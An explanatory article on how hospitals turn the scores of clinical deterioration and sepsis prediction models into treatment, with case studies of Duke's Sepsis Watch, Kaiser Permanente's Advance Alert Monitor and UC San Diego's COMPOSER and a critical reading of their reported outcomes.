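# How clinicians and hospital staff turn the outputs of clinical prediction models into care

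## What lies between a model's score and a clinical action?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's risk of some health event from data in the medical record. Most American hospitals now run such models inside their electronic record systems, chiefly to identify inpatients who are likely to get worse. Before the resulting score can help a patient, someone has to notice it, decide whether it fits her case, and get the attention of the treating clinician (the physician or nurse directly responsible for her care). Then someone has to examine and treat her. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews published deployments and concludes that these practical matters, which researchers have studied less than accuracy, largely determine whether a model influences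 decisions.

### What a model takes in and puts out

eCARTv5 is a widely studied model for hospital wards. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports that it uses demographic details, vital signs, documentation and laboratory values to estimate the risk that a patient will die or move to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Its developers fitted it to 901,491 past admissions using gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

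A physician orders a diagnostic test because she already suspects something, and the result bears on whether the patient has the condition now, whereas a prediction model runs on every patient on the ward, suspected or not, and usually concerns an event that has not happened yet. Suchi Saria calls this "pre-suspicion screening" in HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), and argues that the hours it gains change outcomes. She is describing her own product, a sepsis model that her laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2026, but the distinction also holds for other prediction models.

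Hospitals had early warning scores long before machine learning. The British standard is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), now in its second version, NEWS2. A nurse compares each vital sign with a printed table and adds up the points. The total runs from 0 to 20, and a score of 7 or more requires urgent review by a senior clinician (*Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*). Experts chose the inputs to NEWS2 from clinical experience. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* criticizes NEWS2 for leaving out age, frailty and laboratory results, and for producing many false positives.

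More data does not guarantee a better score, though. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays. They compared them by the chance that a score ranks a patient who goes on to deteriorate above one who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 reached 0.895 and NEWS 0.829. The Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learned score from the largest vendor of hospital record systems, managed only 0.808, so a table that a nurse can work through by hand beat it. (eCART's developers were among the authors, which is a reason to want the comparison repeated by someone else.)

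### Sepsis and the sepsis bundle

Many of these models target sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to the official count that HealthDay cites. Its early signs, such as fever and confusion, have many other causes. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) call sepsis a clinical diagnosis that clinicians should not rule in or out based on one biomarker.

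Once clinicians recognise sepsis, they work through a sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments to complete within fixed hours. De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026), in *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, list five parts:

- a blood test for lactate, which tends to rise in severe illness
- blood cultures, before antibiotics where feasible
- broad-spectrum antibiotics
- intravenous fluids
- vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure

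The time limit has shrunk from 24 hours in 2004 to one hour in 2018. American hospitals also report to Medicare on a version called SEP-1, which requires the first lactate test, the cultures and the antibiotics within three hours (Albritton and Omerhodzic, 2018, *SEP-1 Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock*).

The 2026 guidelines relaxed the single one-hour deadline for antibiotics. Patients with septic shock, or with probable or definite sepsis, should still get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, SCCM suggests a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient. Treatment therefore depends most on how likely infection is in the particular patient, which a clinician still has to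 judge after a sepsis alert.

### One patient, from data to treatment

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 on her second night after a bowel operation.

At two in the morning, a nursing assistant measures the patient's pulse at 112 and her breathing rate at 24. He notes both on paper and types them into the record an hour later, after finishing his round. Until then, the model's score is based on values from the evening, when she looked well. Amusa and colleagues found that missing, delayed and inconsistent measurements, among other data problems, weaken models in use.

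The software then computes her score. Some models do this at fixed intervals, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates every 15 minutes according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. If the laboratory feed is down, the new score will not include her latest blood results, and perhaps no one on the ward will know.

Her score crosses the threshold the hospital has set for sending an alert. A committee of physicians, nurses and informatics staff might have chosen that threshold months earlier. Had she scored slightly lower, the system would not have sent an alert, and staff might have been reassured. Edelson and colleagues warn that a tool can create this false sense of security when it misses deteriorating patients.

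Next, the alert has to reach the patient's bedside nurse, a physician, or someone outside the team treating her. Alerts can malfunction, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists faulty logic, wrong clinical content, interface problems and clashes between alerts that share a trigger. A change in hospital policy can also break an alert that used to work.

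In this hospital the alert goes to a rapid response nurse. Rapid response teams have critical-care experience, and ward staff call them when a patient may be deteriorating. Some hospitals now send them the model's alerts as well. The nurse opens the chart and sees a pulse that has climbed since the evening, a rising white cell count and no antibiotics. She might instead have glanced at the alert and moved on. Alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many unhelpful ones, can also delay responses. *MEWS++* cites evidence that staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms needing no action rises.

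An intermediary is a clinician outside the treating team who screens alerts and passes on those that matter. Rapid response nurses do this job for Sepsis Watch, the system at Duke University Hospital. When a nurse telephones the surgical resident on call, the resident may be in the operating theatre, or may listen and disagree. Some hospitals try to shorten this step with a "code sepsis", in which several staff gather at the bedside after a positive screen. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) suggests the practice, on evidence it rates as low in certainty.

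The resident examines the patient and finds her drowsy, with a tender abdomen. Uncontrolled pain or internal bleeding could have produced much the same pulse and breathing rate as an infection, and the examination gives him a chance to distinguish between them. At this step, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, could lead him to treat her for infection while she is bleeding.

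He orders cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics and a scan. A pharmacist releases the antibiotics and the bedside nurse gives them. If the patient's intravenous line has failed, the nurse can't give the first dose until someone places a new one.

After a patient's score crosses the threshold, six steps follow: delivery of the alert, chart review, the call, the examination, the order and the treatment. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, about 74 of every 100 patients the model correctly flags will be treated. Much of the work of connecting these steps is informal, such as knowing which resident to call and how to present the case. Elish and Watkins, who studied Sepsis Watch, use the term "repair work" for the human effort of mending the routines and relationships that a new system disrupts.

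### Why someone must sort the flagged patients

Sensitivity is the share flagged among patients who will have the predicted event, and specificity is the share not flagged among patients who will not. Clinicians most directly experience the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate, shows how the three are related. At 60% sensitivity, the model flags 30 of the 50 and misses 20. At 90% specificity, it wrongly flags a tenth of the other 950, which is 95 people. Staff receive 125 alerts, of which 30 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 24%. About three in four alerts are false, even at 90% specificity, because patients who will stay well outnumber the others by 19 to 1. If only 10 of the 1,000 were going to deteriorate, the same model would flag 6 of them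 and 99 others, and the positive predictive value would drop below 6%.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures below are also invented, for the same 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 80% | 40 | 190 | 10 | 17% |
| Middle | 60% | 90% | 30 | 95 | 20 | 24% |
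| High | 40% | 98% | 20 | 19 | 30 | 51% |

No row is correct in itself. The choice depends on how many charts the staff can read and on what a missed patient costs.

The same arithmetic applies to real scores. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, a NEWS threshold of 5 would have flagged 115,301 hospital stays, nearly a third of the total, and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 in which the patient deteriorated. eCART at a matched threshold would have flagged 41,540 fewer stays and caught 66 fewer of those deteriorations. Even so, only 17.3% of eCART scores of 94 or above were followed within 24 hours by death or a move to intensive care, so a score of 94 does not mean a 94% risk.

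Someone therefore has to sort the alerts. A nurse might read the charts for all 125 and set aside 70 of the 95 false alerts because the patient is already being treated or has an obvious harmless reason for a fast pulse. She might also wrongly set aside 2 of the 30 true alerts. She would then call the treating clinicians about the remaining 53, of which 28 concern patients who will deteriorate. Just over half of the calls would therefore matter, compared with about one in four of the unsorted alerts. However, she would have dismissed two patients who will deteriorate, and she would have spent more than ten hours reading charts if each took five minutes.

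False alerts are also hard to count. If the model flags a patient and prompt treatment keeps her out of intensive care, the predicted event never happens, and a simple tally would count the alert as false.

### How alerts reach people

Amusa and colleagues sort the forms of delivery by what the recipient has to do. The most common is the pop-up, a window that blocks the record until the user responds. It is hard to miss, but users soon resent it if the threshold is low. A passive display puts the score in a column of the chart or on a dashboard, where it doesn't interrupt anyone but may go unread. A worklist ranks every patient above the threshold by risk, and suits someone whose job is to go down the list, such as a pharmacist looking for likely drug reactions. Some alerts link directly to an order set, a prepared bundle of tests and treatments that the clinician can approve together. Others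 go out as a page or message to a named person or team.

When a person delivers a prediction by phone, the recipient can ask questions. An email may be enough for predictions that can wait. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital team that prefers to send these emails to one coordinator. The team works with the recipients beforehand to write down what they should do about the prediction.

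More urgent alerts should interrupt clinicians more, but hospitals do not always judge urgency as their clinicians would. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, while the clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change care.

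### Two kinds of monitoring, two kinds of explanation

"Monitoring" has two meanings in this field. Alert monitoring is watching the model's output to act on individual patients, as the rapid response nurse did. Model monitoring is watching the model's data, accuracy and effects to decide whether to correct, retrain or switch it off. Model monitoring usually calls for different people and runs over weeks or months. If the positive predictive value in the invented hospital fell from 24% to 12% over a winter, the nurse would notice some bad shifts, but someone would have to count across hundreds of patients to establish that the model had got worse. One common cause of such a decline is drift, a change in patients, data or practice that alters how a model performs after launch.

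Explanations divide in a similar way. A local explanation covers why the model gave a particular patient her score. For example, her pulse and white cell count may have raised it, while her normal blood pressure lowered it. A global explanation covers how the model behaves in general, including its inputs, accuracy and limits, such as the fact that one alert in four is right or that the developers never tested the model on pregnant women. The NEWS points table provides much of both kinds of explanation, since anyone can see which vital signs earned the points. A model is a black box if its users cannot follow how it turns inputs into a score. The mathematics may be too complex to follow, as with hundreds of decision trees added together, or the vendor may keep the workings private. Epic had not published the structure or parameters of its Deterioration Index when *Predicting Intensive Care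 Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* appeared. Researchers disagree about how much of either kind of explanation a clinician needs before acting on an alert.

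## How did nurses at Duke turn sepsis scores into treatment?

Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, already had an early warning alert, a pop-up in the electronic record, when it began work on a replacement, Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the old alert fired more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The figures come from an evaluation by Armando Bedoya, a Duke critical-care physician who also worked on Sepsis Watch, and his colleagues.

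There is more detail in HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis* (2023), a promotional case study from a health-technology association that rates hospitals' record systems. HIMSS counts 447 pop-ups a day for an average of 42 patients, or more than ten per patient. NEWS supplied the scores, and some of the patients it flagged were very fit people with low resting blood pressure. Only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis. (These figures are rough at best. HIMSS also writes in one place that 63% of the alerts were false, and in another that false alerts outnumbered true ones by more than 5.5 to 1, which would be about 85%.)

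A clinician who has examined a patient and ruled out sepsis learns nothing from repeated alerts about that patient. Duke therefore had to deal with repetition as well as poor accuracy, and a better model would only have improved accuracy.

### Why the alerts went to rapid response nurses

Frontline clinicians at Duke proposed a new sepsis project in October 2015, and the health system started it the following April. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. They helped build the system, as did most people who have published on it, so outsiders have checked very little of what follows.

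The clinicians concluded from the pop-up that staff already tired of alerts might be the wrong people to receive more. They chose the hospital's rapid response nurses instead. Earlier research had linked rapid response teams to faster resuscitation and better delivery of sepsis bundles. One drawback was that the nurses moved around the whole hospital to care for patients. Another was that they had hardly dealt with the emergency physicians they would now be phoning.

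The team started with the emergency department because most sepsis at Duke appeared there or soon afterwards. By the team's criteria, 55% of cases began within 12 hours of arrival in the department and 68% within 24 hours.

Finding these patients was only part of the problem. One physician urged the team to "think beyond detection", because clinicians believed that most failures happened after someone had recognised sepsis, when nobody followed up. Figures for the 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the department between March and August 2018 give this some support. Staff took blood cultures within three hours in 90% of cases and measured lactate in 77%, but they gave antibiotics in time in only 62%. They completed all three in 51%. Clinicians don't usually order blood cultures unless they suspect an infection, so the gap between 90% and 62% suggests that they often had the suspicion and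 did not finish the treatment. (In some of these cases they may also have decided, correctly, that a patient who met the criteria did not need antibiotics.)

There was also little time to give a warning. Half of these patients met the sepsis criteria within two hours of arriving, so a model that updates its score every hour would score them only once or twice before then. The *2018 Impact Report* from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, gives a median warning of five hours before "clinical presentation". The longer warnings may have come from patients who became septic later in their stay, or the institute may have measured to a later point than when a patient met the criteria.

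### From the record to the telephone

Sepsis Watch ran alongside Epic, Duke's electronic record system, and collected new data from it every five minutes. It used only nurse-verified data, with no direct feed from bedside monitors.

The software then made two separate calculations. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated the risk that the patient would meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Every five minutes, a set of rules checked whether the patient met those criteria already. The hourly score was a prediction and might not come true. The five-minute check compared the patient with a definition, for which Duke's clinicians had chosen the thresholds and time windows, in line with Medicare's SEP-1 measure. Meeting the definition did not settle whether a patient had sepsis, which experts often disagree about. (Duke's own publications also disagree about the four hours.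 The *Impact Report* gives a window of 12 hours, and a project lead's account, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, gives 36.)

The model was a recurrent neural network, a deep learning model that processes a patient's measurements in sequence. Its developers had designed it to work with a statistical method that estimates how each measurement changes between readings. They left that method out of the launch version because the model performed nearly as well without it and was simpler to engineer.

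The model's inputs included age, previous illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results, as well as things clinicians had already done, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics. The developers had found that including these actions made the model more accurate, but it can also make the score follow a physician's suspicion instead of preceding it. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). One physician was willing to bet that any order for blood cultures would lead to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Suchi Saria's phrase "pre-suspicion screening" only partly describes a model like this.

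The nurse saw the results on a tablet, which showed a coloured card for each patient in the emergency department. A black card meant the patient already met the sepsis criteria. Red meant high risk, orange medium and yellow low. Every new patient started on a list called Triage, with the black and red cards at the top.

For each black or red card, the nurse opened the patient's chart and read the notes, laboratory results and medications. The designers had not planned this step. Nurses added it so they could answer the physician's questions, and Sandhu and colleagues described it as part of the workflow by the time of the interviews.

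Then she phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the emergency department. The emergency physicians did not see the Sepsis Watch app, so they learned its results only from the nurses' calls.

The attending decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. If not, the nurse moved the card to a list called Screened. If so, she moved it to Treatment, where the app tracked the parts of the sepsis bundle due within three and six hours. Another list, Monitoring, held patients who needed more evaluation. For patients in treatment, the nurse checked which tests and drugs were missing and called the department about them. She also wrote a note in the record so that the admitting doctor could finish the rest.

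### What the nurse could and could not decide

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak and colleagues describe "a clear directive" that the nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. During the pilot, decisions were divided as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which patients got a red or black card | The software, using thresholds that Duke's clinicians had approved |
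| Whether to call about a red or black card | Nobody: at launch, the rules required a call for every one |
| What to read first and how to present the case | The nurse |
| Whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis | The attending physician |
| Whether the card went to Screened or Treatment | The attending; the nurse moved the card after they had spoken |
| Which tests and drugs to order | The emergency department's own staff |
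| When to chase a missing part of the bundle | The nurse |

At launch, the nurse was supposed to add clinical context to the alerts, get the physician's attention and follow up. She was not really supposed to filter the alerts, since the threshold did that.

In practice, nurses had some choice about when to call. They told Sandhu and colleagues that they were uncomfortable assessing high-risk patients with little information in the chart, and that they often waited for more before calling. Waiting may have made the calls better informed, but each hour used up a quarter of the four-hour prediction window.

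The nurse also had few ways to press a disagreement. One said she did not argue with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician had seen the patient and she was looking at a screen. Another thought it would be hard to push for antibiotics with doctors who did not know her. The arrangement respected the attending's authority and fit Duke's position that Sepsis Watch was decision support, not a diagnostic device. However, a nurse who correctly suspected sepsis could still fail to persuade the physician or decide not to try.

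### How many calls, and how many false alarms?

A card turned red when the model's score passed 60%. At that threshold the positive predictive value was 20%, so the score, like eCART's, did not equal the patient's actual risk. Duke's team chose the threshold to get a high positive predictive value and a manageable number of alerts. They agreed that up to four high-risk alerts an hour was ideal for one nurse.

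On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and about 7 were at high risk. One call for each patient would mean about 21 calls a day. A nurse on a 12-hour shift would make 10 or 11 of them, perhaps more if a physician did not answer the first time. HIMSS counted 447 pop-ups a day under the old system, although those covered more than one department.

Seven high-risk patients a day is also far below the ceiling of four alerts an hour, or 96 a day. The team may have wanted spare capacity for busy hours. They may also have counted alerts rather than patients, so someone who stayed red from noon until six could count several times.

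The emergency department probably received fewer than 21 calls, partly because a patient whose card went from red to black could appear in both counts. Some patients had also left the department by the time they met the sepsis criteria. Of the 2,593 adults who came through between March and August 2018 and developed sepsis, about 14 a day, only 1,377 met the criteria while they were still there. The others did so on a ward, in intensive care or in surgery. If the 14 black cards a day split the same way, nearly half belonged to patients whom the emergency physicians had already handed over.

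If the 20% applies to patients, then of seven red cards a day, one or two would belong to patients who went on to meet the sepsis criteria. The other five or six would be false alarms, which is about 39 a week. This calculation excludes black cards because those patients already met the criteria. An attending could still decide that something other than sepsis was the cause, but Duke does not appear to have published how often that happened.

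The 20% may not be a per-patient figure, however. The model scored each patient every hour, and Sendak and colleagues do not specify whether they counted patients or hourly scores, which can give very different percentages. Suppose five patients have red cards for four hours and then meet the criteria, while five others have red cards for 16 hours and never meet them. The model has then produced 20 correct hourly scores and 80 wrong ones, so only 20% of the scores are correct, even though half of the patients with red cards met the criteria.

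The share of red cards that are right can also be lower than the share of scores that are right. Suppose one patient is red for four hours before meeting the criteria, and eight others are red for two hours each but never meet them. Then 4 of the 20 hourly scores are correct, which is 20% again, but only one red card in nine is right. Depending on how long cards stayed red, seven of them a day could therefore include fewer than one future sepsis patient or as many as three or four.

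None of this includes the patients Sepsis Watch missed. One emergency physician told Sandhu and colleagues about at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

### The silent period, the training and the launch

Before launch, Duke ran Sepsis Watch on live data for three months without sending anything to frontline staff. The team used this silent period to adjust to changes in data formats and to test the whole system, from the data feed to the app. Four clinical experts who had helped design the system got access first.

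Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. They looked at each case after a 72-hour delay, when the chart would often show what had happened to the patient. Even during this silent period, Duke still instructed the leaders to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate action.

In the last four weeks, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses, the emergency physicians and the hospital doctors who would take over the patients. Clinicians did most of the promotion, presenting Sepsis Watch to their colleagues as a home-grown tool, while the statisticians and developers stayed in the background. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting work by the many students and trainees.

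The nurses trained in person, first on diagnosing and treating sepsis, which they already knew something about, and then on the workflow, which they practised on a version of the app with invented patients. During the first two weeks of live use, project staff also coached them one to one on their shifts.

The emergency physicians got much less preparation, mainly emails and presentations at faculty meetings, so in the first weeks many did not know what the calls were about. According to one nurse, some worried that they could be sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis.

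Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. The department's medical director had told the physicians to expect calls from then on. The first user was a nurse who had helped design it. The nurse's tablet held the app, a link to the patient records, the phone numbers of the emergency clinicians, a map of the department and a two-minute feedback survey. At the end of each 12-hour shift, the nurse handed the tablet to the next one. The pilot ran for six months, until 5 May 2019.

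### What changed after launch

An early change was to have the rapid response nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly when a treatment was overdue, for example when a physician had ordered antibiotics but nobody had given them yet. The rapid response nurse had been calling the charge nurse who managed intake for the emergency department, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that the information needed to go straight to whoever was caring for the patient.

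The team also removed an early feature of the app that let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, which took the patient's card off the screen. After that, every patient stayed visible. An update in January 2019 lengthened the comment field from 80 to 200 characters and added a mark for tests and drugs that had been ordered. Previously, the app had only shown which ones were complete. The mark helped the nurse tell whether to ask a physician for an order or a bedside nurse to carry one out.

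The most important change was that Duke stopped requiring a call about a new patient if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or had already started treatment. Emergency physicians had complained to Sandhu and colleagues that the calls interrupted them and often told them only what they already knew.

This spared physicians some useless calls, but the nurse now had to judge from the chart whether a physician had already made up his mind, so she was filtering calls after all. If a physician had ordered antibiotics for a mild infection without thinking of sepsis, a nurse could take the order as a sign that sepsis treatment was under way and skip a call that mattered. Duke does not appear to have published how many calls the new rule removed, or whether it led staff to miss any patients.

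Sendak and colleagues report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time.

### Did patients do better?

In August 2018, before launching Sepsis Watch, Duke registered a study (NCT03655626) to compare patients before and after the system's introduction. The main outcome was completion of the sepsis bundle. Secondary outcomes included deaths in hospital, need for intensive care and length of stay. The team also planned to check for overtreatment, such as giving antibiotics to patients who did not need them.

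The Duke team considered randomising patients but decided against it, because expert clinicians can struggle to do a task both with and without a computer's help, and because the small group of trained nurses might have applied their new habits to the comparison patients. Both are fair reasons, but a before-and-after study at one hospital can't separate the effect of a new system from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months.

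The study finished on 5 July 2019 with 32,003 participants, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registry entry. More than seven years later, Duke does not appear to have published the study's results in a peer-reviewed journal.

Less formal figures exist. *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, in Health Data Management, reported preliminary figures that a Duke programme manager presented at a conference in 2019. HIMSS published others in its case study.

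| Measure | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis bundle compliance, Duke University Hospital | 28% | 63% | Health Data Management |
| Sepsis bundle compliance, Duke University Hospital | 31% | 68% | HIMSS |
| Sepsis bundle compliance, Duke Regional Hospital | 49% | 73% | HIMSS |
| Deaths among sepsis patients, three Duke hospitals | 8% | 5.5% | HIMSS |

The improvement in compliance is probably real. The *Impact Report* also claims that compliance doubled, based on the figures Duke sends to Medicare each quarter. But these accounts are unlikely to be independent, and the size of the gain depends on the starting point. The 28% is average compliance with Medicare's bundle from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018. Sendak and colleagues, who counted only antibiotics, lactate and cultures within three hours, found 51% compliance in the last six months of roughly the same period.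 The two measures cover different treatments and probably different patients, so the 63% isn't comparable with the 51%. Nobody has published a later figure using the measure that gave 51%.

The cause of the gain is less clear. Medicare was moving towards publishing hospitals' SEP-1 results, which gave Duke a reason to improve anyway, and staff were receiving weekly reports on their compliance. A nurse who phones about missing antibiotics would also raise compliance even if a much simpler rule than a neural network had picked the patients. The pilot tested the model, the nurse and the extra attention together. I would guess that the follow-up calls produced much of the gain, because patients had often been getting cultures without timely antibiotics.

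The deaths figure is the most striking but the least well supported. HIMSS gives no dates, patient numbers or adjustment for how ill the patients were, and it credits its own rating scheme with guiding the project. A system that looks for sepsis early could also easily lower the death rate without saving any lives, because it finds milder cases. If 8 of a hospital's 100 recorded sepsis patients die, the rate is 8%. Adding 45 milder cases, all of whom would have survived anyway, lowers the rate to 5.5% with the same 8 deaths.

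Some of the confusion also appears in the research literature. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits Sepsis Watch with improving compliance, but the figures it cites, 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures, are Duke's from before the launch.

### Sepsis Watch in 2025 and 2026

Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals, Duke Regional and Duke Raleigh, in June 2019. An undated Duke Health page for referring physicians describes it as a system that its hospitals use to identify patients in the early stages of sepsis.

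In the most recent research, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model outside Duke. Their paper, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, used data from 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. This kind of test can show whether the scores still pick out the right patients in a new place, but not whether nurses there could get physicians to act on them. There appear to be no published figures from 2025 or 2026 on who staffs Sepsis Watch at Duke, what threshold it uses or how many calls the nurses make.

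## Who receives the alerts in other hospitals, and did patients do better?

Duke sent the model's alerts to emergency physicians through one nurse and has published little about whether patients benefited. Other hospitals have used two intermediaries or none, and several have published death rates.

### Kaiser Permanente: remote nurses for 21 hospitals

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an integrated health system, began testing Advance Alert Monitor at two of its hospitals in November 2013. Its model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Every hour it estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. The program issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold it catches about half of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for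 every 35 patients.

*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser extended the program to its other 19 hospitals. Clinicians had seen the scores on their own dashboards during the pilot, but Kaiser removed the scores before the expansion. Now a nurse working remotely sees each alert first and reads the patient's chart. If the chart supports the alert, she contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, and they review the case together. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and consults the physician, who can start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps checking the chart to make sure the local staff have followed the protocol.

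Kaiser therefore has two intermediaries where Duke had one. The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the physician and document it, and compliance has stayed above 90%, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality. Each hospital needs 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, which at 40 hours a week each is enough to keep one on duty around the clock, but without cover for holidays or sickness. The program handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day, so these nurses also have time to visit other high-risk patients.

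Kaiser introduced the program in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, used the staggered dates to evaluate it. They compared hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold, 15,487 at hospitals with the program and 28,462 at hospitals without it. For the second group, they worked out afterwards who would have triggered an alert. Both groups included everyone above the threshold, whether or not anyone responded.

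In the 30 days after the alert, 15.8% of the first group died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for severity of illness, age, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was about 16% lower in the first group (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients in the first group also went to intensive care less often and left hospital sooner.

Escobar and colleagues estimate that the program prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, or 520 a year among about 153,000 hospital stays. (Three per 1,000 of 153,000 is closer to 460. The higher figure fits the roughly 172,000 stays a year that include patients admitted directly to intensive care, whom the program did not cover.)

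Staggering the start dates helps because hospital death rates often fall anyway, and it lets researchers compare hospitals with and without a program in the same month. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which mortality was already improving before a rapid response system was introduced. But Kaiser randomised only the order of the first three hospitals, and it scheduled the other 16 around geography and the availability of its implementation teams. The comparison group also included a full year in which no hospital had the program.

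It is unclear how the program saved lives. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes to patients' care directives. Patients in the program were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that does not explain why fewer people died. The nurses may have helped in ways too varied to show up in the records. The researchers also say they cannot rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture.

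That second explanation is more plausible because intensive care admissions also fell among patients who never triggered an alert, with a relative risk of 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99). The alerts cannot have caused this directly, but the extra rapid response nurses might have.

A smaller problem is that the analysis counted patients with missing or incomplete outcomes as survivors. Follow-up seems to have ended with the study in February 2019, when all 19 hospitals had the program. Any deaths missed in the last month would therefore make the program look better than it was. But there were only about 1,000 alerted stays a month, so this could explain only a small part of the difference.

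### UC San Diego: the bedside nurse

COMPOSER, a deep learning model at the University of California San Diego, estimates the risk that an emergency patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. The model labels a case "indeterminate" and doesn't give an alert if the patient's data differ too much from its training data. A nurse sees the alert, with the main reasons for the score, when opening the patient's chart.

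The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that sepsis treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55% of alerts and closed only 5.9% without an answer. The answer records what the nurse intended to do and doesn't show whether she spoke to a physician. The team chose nurses to receive the alerts because they open charts more often than emergency physicians, who may have 15 to 20 patients at once.

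This nurse belongs to the treating team, so she is not an intermediary in the sense used for Duke and Kaiser. But she does screen the alerts, and unlike a remote nurse she can look at the patient. The workload was also small, at about 235 alerts a month across the two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after. They report that the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, and that compliance with the sepsis bundle rose by 5 percentage points to 53.4%.

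The reported 1.9-point reduction in mortality is the difference between the 9.5% observed after launch and the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. The model allowed for season, patient numbers, COVID-19 and other factors. Mortality before launch was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points, and more than half of the reported benefit comes from the predicted rise. The prediction may be right, since the period after launch included a winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. Deaths also fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

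The number of alerts is another reason to doubt that the alerts alone improved survival. At 235 a month, there were about 1,120 alerts during the study. In earlier tests at the same threshold, about 20% of alerts were correct, which would be about 225 patients with sepsis. At a death rate of about 11 in every 100 sepsis patients, about 25 of them would have died without the alerts. The researchers estimate that 22 additional patients survived, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Perhaps the alerts were right more often in live use, or the flagged patients were much sicker than average. Otherwise, something besides the individual alerts must have helped, such as greater awareness of sepsis among staff, which the researchers themselves suggest.

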